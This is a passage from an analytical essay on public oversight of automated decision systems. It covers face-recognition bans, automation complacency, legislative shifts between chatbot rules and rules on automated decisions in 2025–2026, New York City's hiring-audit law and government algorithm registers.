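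The San Francisco vote came before the first widely known wrongful arrest in the US based on a false face match, the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020. Evidence published after the vote gave the bans some support. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, although some of the most accurate showed much smaller differences.

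It would therefore be unfair to call the bans hasty, since a city can lift a ban if the technology improves but can't undo the time someone has spent in custody. A better criticism is that a ban can replace scrutiny, because officials who assume that police aren't using a technology have less reason to ask for records of its use. After San Francisco's ban, its police asked other forces to run at least five searches, though none produced a match.

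Some bans were short-lived. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's specific approval, but a 2022 law allowed it under certain conditions. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then permitted it for violent crime investigations in July 2022 amid concern about the city's murder rate. Its police then received live alerts from a privately run camera network for about two years, apparently outside the city's rules, before the police chief paused them in 2025.

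Public pressure helped create a control in New Orleans, and the same kind of pressure later helped weaken it. In 2020 people were worried about police abuses, and by 2022 many were more worried about murder. The later rules could have been an improvement if somebody had checked that police were following them, because limited use with good records is easier to study than a total ban or unrestricted use. But the council evidently had no reliable way of finding out about the live alerts.

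### Staff who stop checking

Complacency can affect the people who work with a system or the general public, and the evidence for each is quite different. In the first kind, called automation complacency, staff who have come to rely on a system may check its output less carefully, even if they see that output every day and know it can be wrong.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed problems the aid didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. The same researchers later found that people made fewer such errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

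Suppose a benefits officer reviews 50 automated decisions a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will come across an error about once every 20 working days. If she stops reading the files and approves everything, she will still be right 99.9% of the time and will work much faster. A manager who counts completed files may think her performance has improved.

This is a reason to doubt that a human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard. Michigan's staff-assisted fraud findings were also often wrong, although the cause may have been missing documents rather than complacency.

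Too many false alarms can also make people stop checking, as the FAA may have feared when it disabled the warning at Guam. People learn that checking is a waste of time when an alarm is nearly always wrong, as they do when a system is nearly always right.

Public attention probably has only a modest effect on how carefully staff review automated decisions. A scandal may make them more careful for a while, but journalists cannot watch an officer work through dozens of files in an afternoon. The second experiment suggests that it matters more whether someone will later check the officer's work. Such checks would also let managers measure accuracy as well as the number of files completed.

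### A public that gets used to a system

It's harder to establish whether the public becomes complacent. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König, Felfeli, Achtziger and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a test of what people will accept, and reports two studies in Germany with over 3,000 participants in total.

The researchers used a conjoint design, a method from market research that works out what people value from the choices they make. Each participant saw ten pairs of algorithms and chose one from each pair, or neither. In the first study, all the algorithms predicted burglaries. The second added algorithms that predict skin cancer. They varied in four ways:

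| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Only the developer understands how it works; the organisation using it does too; independent experts test it |
| Public involvement | None; people affected give their opinion; they must consent |
| Effectiveness | It correctly predicts 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 cases (85, 90 or 95 in some versions) |
| Yearly cost per household | €6, €12 or €18 |

Participants valued transparency, but not very much. They would give it up for an increase of about 4 to 6 percentage points in the share of cases the algorithm caught. For example, the average participant would prefer a secret algorithm that predicted 16 of every 100 burglaries to a transparent one that predicted 10. Participants valued testing by independent experts no more than letting the police force itself understand roughly how the software worked, although expert testing would be far better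 at finding a hidden bias.

The results were similar for policing and skin cancer and did not vary consistently with how much participants knew about algorithms. Participants also had no clear idea what counted as good performance. In the first study, telling some of them that a human expert would predict only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference to their choices.

König and colleagues conclude that citizens are unlikely to put much pressure on governments to make algorithms accountable. That is plausible for people with no personal reason to worry, but the researchers note that people harmed by an algorithm might answer differently. Ofqual's experience supports this. Consultation respondents overwhelmingly backed the aims of its grading model, yet pupils rejected the results within days. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and then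 change their minds very quickly once it affects an individual.

Another important limitation of the design is that participants learned how many burglaries or cancers an algorithm would catch, but not how many false alarms it would raise. Two fraud detectors could each catch 15 of 100 cheats, yet one might wrongly accuse 50 honest claimants and the other 5,000. Michigan's false fraud findings were errors of this kind. People might have given more weight to independent testing if the choices had shown the number of false alarms.

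The studies that found a preference for results over transparency did not follow people over time, so they do not show habituation. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) comes closer to studying habituation, although its subject is the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and AI systems have since become standard tools for Korean commentators. Kwak analysed about 1,900 hours of their broadcasts from 2016 to 2025.

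By the 2020s, an AI estimate of who was winning was on screen about 98% of the time in a sample of the main broadcasts. On the channel with the longest record, commentators mentioned AI or its estimates in only 2.63% of sentences, up from 0.38% in 2016–17. The share of those sentences that named AI without mentioning a graph or a percentage fell from about three-quarters early on to about half by the 2020s. By then, commentators often gave a player's chances of winning without saying that software had calculated them.

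That does no harm in Go, where the software plays better than any commentator. It might matter in a welfare office, where staff could start saying that a claimant "is high risk" instead of saying that a program gave the claimant a high score. The first wording sounds like a fact about the person and gives a colleague less reason to ask how the program reached the score. Kwak is careful not to claim that commentators became less critical, and some viewers still challenged the software in the live chat. The study records a change in how people talk, and we can only guess whether they also check less carefully.

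Surveys do not show that familiarity generally makes people less concerned. In the UK survey, driverless cars and police facial recognition were about equally well known, but far fewer people were worried about facial recognition. Concern about several uses of AI also grew between the survey's two waves, when people were presumably becoming more familiar with the technology. The lower concern about facial recognition might reflect habituation, or people may think that it helps to catch criminals. Distinguishing these explanations would require interviewing the same people before and after a system came into use.

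### When each outcome is likely

Public anger led to quick withdrawal or a ban where officials could give up the system cheaply:

| System | Cost of giving it up | What followed the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, England | Low at first, since teachers' grades were ready | Withdrawal in four days |
| Facial recognition, San Francisco | Low, since police were not using it | A ban in advance |
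| Apple Card | High for the bank, but nobody had to withdraw the card | An inquiry into nearly 400,000 applications |
| Robodebt | High, because the budget relied on the savings | Almost three years of further use |

The pattern comes from the cases in the table, so they cannot also be used to test it. There are also only four of them, and they differ in several other ways. Exam pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt claimants had neither advantage, and they also faced the stigma of an accusation. A better test would be a system that was expensive for governments to abandon but had many sympathetic victims who could see the fault. If officials withdrew it within weeks, that would suggest cost matters less than it seems to here.

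Scrutiny seems to require a body that already has access to the records. New York's financial regulator could demand the Apple Card applications, whereas Ofqual was judging a model it had helped to design. Scrutiny also takes time. A regulator can study loan decisions for 16 months while the bank carries on lending, but Ofqual had results due, and pupils without a university place could not wait that long. When a decision is urgent and no one has tested the system beforehand, officials may have little choice but to defend it or drop it.

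Complacency is most likely when a system works well on average, its errors affect scattered people, and nobody has to account for missing them. Staff then have little reason to look closely, and most of the public never encounters a mistake. Attention may return after a scandal, but Eisensee and Strömberg's results suggest that this partly depends on what else is in the news.

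## Does attention to chatbots draw oversight away from less visible systems?

In 1999 US television news covered a school shooting and left out a deadly storm in India. Something similar could happen in a legislature, since a committee that spends a month on chatbots can't spend that month on benefits software. In 2025 and 2026 several governments did act on chatbots or AI-made images around the time that they dropped, delayed or rejected rules for automated decisions:

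| Place and date | Automated decisions about people | Chatbots and AI images |
|---|---|---|
| California, October 2025 | Governor vetoed limits on AI in employment | Governor signed the first companion chatbot law |
| US government, from December 2025 | President attacked state laws on algorithmic discrimination | President's order spared state child safety laws |
| Colorado, 2026 | State repealed most duties to look for faults | State passed a chatbot safety law |
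| EU, July 2026 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems | Banned "nudification" apps |
| California, September 2026 | Governor signed a narrower employment law | Governor signed stricter chatbot laws |

The order of events mostly suggests causes other than distraction in the first four rows, although they look like examples of it. The last row shows the opposite pattern.

### Colorado swaps patrols for alarms

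In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad AI law in any US state. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from January 2027.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the legislature removed companies' duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Companies also no longer have to run a risk management programme, assess a system's impact or report to the attorney general.

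The remaining requirements mostly help individuals. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a company must tell people that it uses software in such decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

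Colorado gave up what McCubbins and Schwartz called police patrols and kept fire alarms. Suppose an employer's software screens 10,000 applicants and marks down anyone who has taken a career break, most of whom are women. The 2024 law would have required the employer to assess the software and report any discrimination it discovered. Under the new law, each rejected applicant gets a letter. A woman marked down for a career break can correct false data, but her break is real, and the law does not require the employer to correct a score. As with a lender's adverse action notice, she can't tell from one letter that the software has treated women worse.

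The old law's patrols would have been weak because each company would have inspected itself. But they would have produced records covering thousands of decisions, and the attorney general would have learned of some faults without waiting for a complaint.

The law also has gaps. It excludes certain uses of software for fraud prevention, so it may not cover a system that wrongly flags people for fraud, as Michigan's did. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action, if the office thinks a fix is possible.

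The law firm Goodwin takes a more favourable view in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It notes that banks and credit unions have lost their exemptions, and that the law now covers software with more than a trivial influence on a decision. Developers and their customers also can't use a contract to pass on liability for discrimination, so Goodwin expects both to keep testing their systems. That may well happen at large firms with cautious lawyers. But the incentive is fear of a discrimination claim, and nobody can bring one until somebody notices the discrimination.

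Attention to chatbots does not explain the repeal well. Polis had reservations about the AI law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators tried to amend it twice in 2025, all before the state passed its chatbot law. By spring 2026, legislators also faced more immediate pressures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites extensive industry opposition and a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that the law was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered xAI's request to block it. The law was also about to take effect, so legislators could not put off the question again.

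Goodwin also mentions the EU's decision to delay its own AI rules, but EU negotiators agreed to the delay only a week before Polis signed the bill. A legislative committee had already recommended the bill by then, so the agreement can hardly have shaped it.

The two Colorado laws now have the same enforcer, the attorney general's department, which is writing rules for both. In October 2026, EPIC commented on the two together and warned that the draft rules would let companies avoid responsibility for automated decisions. If work on chatbots does displace other oversight, it could happen in this department because it has a fixed number of lawyers.

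### A delay and a ban in one EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its heaviest requirements to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and essential services. Those requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment postponed the requirements by 16 months for stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

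The same amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It also applies to general image tools if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

A scandal prompted the ban. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and users of the social network X flooded the site with sexualised fakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) credits the ban to the scandal and a group of 57 members of the European Parliament. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Andrews (*MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*)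 that governments had regarded bans as almost toxic at the time. She thought only a "massive cross-country scandal" would have made them consider one like this. She said this after the scandal, so her view may reflect some hindsight.

The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, about a month before the Grok scandal, so outrage over Grok can't have caused the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a campaign for lighter regulation that EU leaders had begun in October 2024.

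Including the ban might have made the proposal easier to pass, because some members who disliked the delay may have accepted the package to get the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that he was glad the compromise included it. The final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but members voted on the whole text, so the result doesn't show what they thought of each part.

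The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. Without them, a company can't easily prove that its hiring software is accurate enough, because nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and checking procedures the Act requires, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

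Yet legislators were willing to ban nudification apps without such a standard, leaving regulators to work out what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Part of the difference is complexity, since anyone can recognise a fake nude picture but recognising a biased hiring score takes data on many applicants. Under Gormley's scheme, fake nude pictures would fall in the hearing room category and biased hiring scores in the board room category.

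The amendment also delayed a rule for visible products, giving companies with existing systems four more months to start marking AI-generated content. And it let more organisations use sensitive personal data to look for bias, which could help to find faults in less visible systems, such as eligibility and risk-scoring tools.

### Washington's exception for children

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), treats child safety rules differently from rules against algorithmic discrimination. It cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful state law, on the ground that the ban might force AI models to give false results. The order also calls for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws that conflict with its policy but leave lawful child safety protections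 in place. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, similarly separates child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

The worry about false results has some basis. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a rule requiring equal approval rates would make a lender ignore accurate predictions. But a model can also be wrong about a group because its data are bad, and requiring checks for discrimination is one way to find such errors.

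The order could not repeal Colorado's law. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts advised state legislators in January 2026 to expect administrative obstacles, as well as lawsuits over the order itself. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Colorado was probably easier to influence than most states because its law had not taken effect and faced a lawsuit, and its governor had publicly supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

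The clearest attempt to trade one kind of oversight for the other came that same month. In *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Stan (2026) reports that the administration was negotiating with Congress to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital copies of real people. If Congress had agreed, it would have added protection against well-known harms in exchange for removing other rules. This is a kind of distraction, but it works through bargaining and doesn't require anyone to forget about the less visible systems.

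How much oversight those systems would lose depends on which state laws Congress blocks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by a Republican and a Democrat. The draft would override state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law on how an employer or a lender uses finished software might survive. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

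*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the proposals in November, when Congress had passed none of them. It found that the drafts concentrate on development and exempt state governments' own purchases, so states would probably still set the rules for their own benefits software.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law and vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covered employers' use of software to make decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used such software, and to tell anyone they disciplined or dismissed if software had mainly made the decision.

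HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools. He also expected the state's privacy agency to address part of the problem. Employers had made similar complaints. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, argued that the bill's definition could cover everyday software and that small employers would need expensive legal advice. JD Supra's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill* reports industry warnings about very high compliance costs.

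Newsom also vetoed a stricter chatbot bill that day, AB 1064, because he feared it would stop children from using such tools altogether. Breadth and cost seem to have counted against both chatbot and workplace software bills, so his decisions are weak evidence that he cared about chatbots and not about workplace software.

A year later, when chatbots were even more prominent, Newsom signed a new version of the workplace bill, SB 947, 20 days after he signed Adam's Law. If chatbots were crowding out other subjects, the bill should have done worse than before. It bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) say in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state does this. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker must get a notice afterwards.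 An employer also may not use software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, including limits on AI in patient care, and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory.

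The bill had also become narrower. SB 7 covered hiring and promotion, while the restrictions Tobey and colleagues describe in SB 947 concern discipline and dismissal. Job applicants have no union where they are applying, and a rejected applicant is less likely than a dismissed employee to learn that software was involved. The narrower bill therefore probably left out the people least likely to notice a fault.

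### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US.

Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what harm AI was capable of causing. Later experiments also asked how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

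The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

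One result does look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects they tested for existed, three or four of the 69 tests would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a single odd result isn't very surprising.

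The experiments are good evidence that these headlines don't generally make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee with ten hours for hearings has to divide them among subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the findings don't settle what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. The experiments also didn't compare chatbots with less visible systems. A chatbot harming a child is a present harm, so it might compete with benefits software for attention more directly than a story about human extinction does.

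### Could chatbots have helped other AI rules?

The opposite view is that concern about one use of AI makes people more interested in the rest. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues, citing Hoes and Gilardi, that claims of distraction are usually false. The dates give this view some support, since Colorado passed its broad AI law in 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. When Newsom signed the workplace bills, the union leader Lorena Gonzalez told Johnson that Newsom was catching up with Americans' overwhelming feelings about AI. She had an obvious reason to say so, and unions had been fighting over surveillance and unfair dismissal long before chatbots, but it probably helped the bills that legislators were now used to voting on AI.

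The claim that attention to chatbots draws oversight away from less visible systems is no easier to prove than the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that such talk distracts from those harms by driving investment in AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. ChatGPT may also explain both the new chatbot laws and the weakening of laws on automated decisions. Its success made parents and legislators worry about chatbots. It also made governments anxious to attract AI companies, and therefore more receptive to businesses' complaints about broad regulation. The two changes in the law could then have happened together without either causing the other.

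I think attention most likely protected chatbot rules from pressures that applied to nearly all AI regulation. Companies complained about costs in both fields, and California's chatbot audits became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. But politicians find it much harder to vote against a law named after a dead teenager than against an impact assessment. This is close to what Culpepper would predict. If so, less interest in chatbots wouldn't necessarily have saved Colorado's assessments or kept the EU to its original date.

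Comparing states would be a better test. If attention to chatbots draws oversight away from less visible systems, the twelve states that passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 should have been less likely than similar states to adopt or keep rules on automated decisions. Researchers would have to account for party control and how active each legislature is, since a busy legislature may pass both kinds of law. Colorado will offer a smaller test in 2027, when the attorney general's office must enforce the state's chatbot and automated-decision laws and decide how many investigators to assign to each.

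## Can notices, registers and audits make up for low visibility?

Colorado's new law relies on people who receive a letter to find much of what goes wrong. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in November 2021 (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021) and enforced since July 2023, has a similar weakness. With this law, the city tried to expose biased hiring software without waiting for a scandal. Researchers and state auditors have both studied how it works in practice.

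### What employers must publish

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates beforehand that it will use the software and what characteristics the software assesses.

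The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects applicants from different groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software advances 300 of the men (30%) and 210 of the women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not require them to improve it.

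Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers software that "substantially assists" a decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a writing test 25% has to publish an audit. If the employer lowers the software to 34% and raises the interview to 41%, it probably doesn't have to, even though the same software may still decide many borderline cases.

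### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

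These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City, so the law changed some behaviour.

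An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. The penalty for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. In the Cornell sample, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

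Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find, 116 in all, and reported in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell result, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. The Cornell sample had 13 distinct reports, with about 30 ratios in each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one.

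A larger problem is that 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. Suppose an audit covers 100 applicants known to belong to one group, of whom the software selected 40, while the most successful group had a selection rate of 50%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them belonged to this group and the software rejected them all, the group's true selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio about 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others.

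An employer may also publish an audit based on pooled data from several companies that use the same product, so readers often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one gave them scores from a random number generator, so its results don't show how the software treats real people. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

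### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper. These involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies had posted the results.

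Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from those that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published audits. Both reviews therefore looked at employers that had made some effort to comply. An employer that used covered software and published nothing could not have been in the sample, so the 17 potential breaches are little evidence of how common that most basic breach is.

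The department had relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any. It had received none by January 2024, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the total over the two years as "very few", and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports two.

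The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. According to RiskTemplate, three of the 12 calls got through, eight went to the state labour department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that a low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

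### Why applicants did not complain

A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because an employer that breaks the notice rule also withholds the information people would need to report the breach. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered software and 50 of them tell applicants about it. Those 50 have obeyed the rule, so only applicants to the other 950 have a valid complaint about missing notice, and they have no way of knowing it.

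Even a proper New York notice comes too early to expose a bad decision, because the employer hasn't decided anything yet. A US lender's adverse action notice, by contrast, follows a refusal and gives reasons. A job applicant who is later rejected, or hears nothing, doesn't learn whether the software was responsible. As the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, job-seekers are "none the wiser". Like refused borrowers, they also can't detect bias from their own result alone.

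The notice is meant to let people avoid software they distrust. But employers don't have to offer another way to apply unless a different law requires it, for example because of a disability, so most people can opt out only by not applying for the job.

Other states have copied the notice requirement more readily than the audit requirement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the software, the data it uses and where the data came from. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, which would probably have helped rejected applicants most. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, but by June 2026 it had postponed the rules on what a notice must contain.

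### How the city responded

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more technical help and closer checks on the yearly audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. It said it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

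The second reason is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. The first is more understandable, because the department also enforces the city's consumer protection law, and staff who search for missing hiring audits can't spend that time helping people who have already reported a loss. McCubbins and Schwartz described a similar preference for acting on known complaints.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and had rarely used it. The Comptroller's staff showed how the department might begin, by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring software.

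WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities, along with prices and subscriptions. These changes will help test whether the law was badly designed or simply lacked an active enforcer.

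### Lists of government systems

Governments have tried to make their own software visible by publishing algorithm registers, which list the systems they use. A register could help where a notice can't, since a journalist or auditor can read it without having been affected by any of the systems. But it can only help if officials list the right systems.

New York City's agencies report their tools every year under another law, Local Law 35. The 2023 list had 46 tools from 14 agencies, and the technology office that compiles it has no power to make an agency remove bias (City of New York, 2025). A council member asked why tools that state auditors had found at the Department of Education were missing from the list, and an official replied that agencies are responsible for identifying and reporting their own tools (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and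 agency reports*, 2024).

The Comptroller reviewed the city's use of AI again in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, as of April, the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to assess the tools and take complaints. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

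National registers have similar gaps. The UK government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. A 2023 National Audit Office survey of public bodies had already found 74 AI uses in operation. In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations told the Court of Audit in 2024 about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. In the US, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 20 federal agencies' AI inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15.

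| Register | Size when last counted here | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 46 tools, 2023 | Tools that agencies fail to report |
| UK | 33 records, January 2025 | Many systems already in use |
| Netherlands | About 1,000 algorithms, 2025 | Most AI systems known to auditors in 2024 |
| US federal government | More than 1,700 uses, December 2024 | Defence and intelligence |
| EU database | Main duties begin in December 2027 | Most private users; police and migration entries closed to the public |

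The sizes of the Dutch and US lists can't be compared directly, because the Dutch register includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, while the US inventory covers only AI but includes projects still in development. A rising total may mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they are using more software. The best measure of reporting is to search for systems independently and see what share of them were already listed. The Dutch figure is 5%.

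The planned EU database will mainly list high-risk products and their suppliers. Public authorities will also have to register their use of such products, but most private companies will not. Someone turned down for a job might therefore find a hiring product in the database without learning whether the employer used it.

It is hard to find a documented case in which a register entry led an agency to correct a faulty system. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows why an entry might not be enough. DUO gave larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and used an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate for fraud, based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. In 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students whose lawyers they had contacted came from migrant backgrounds. DUO stopped using the algorithm, the minister apologised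 after an outside investigation, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate about 10,000 students.

An accurate register entry would have listed those three criteria, none of which mentions ethnicity. The bias became apparent only when someone looked at the people DUO had accused. Similarly, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had internal evidence that its software for vetting benefit advance requests selected some groups disproportionately. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, brought this to light in 2024 through a freedom of information request.

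### Why seeing a system is not enough

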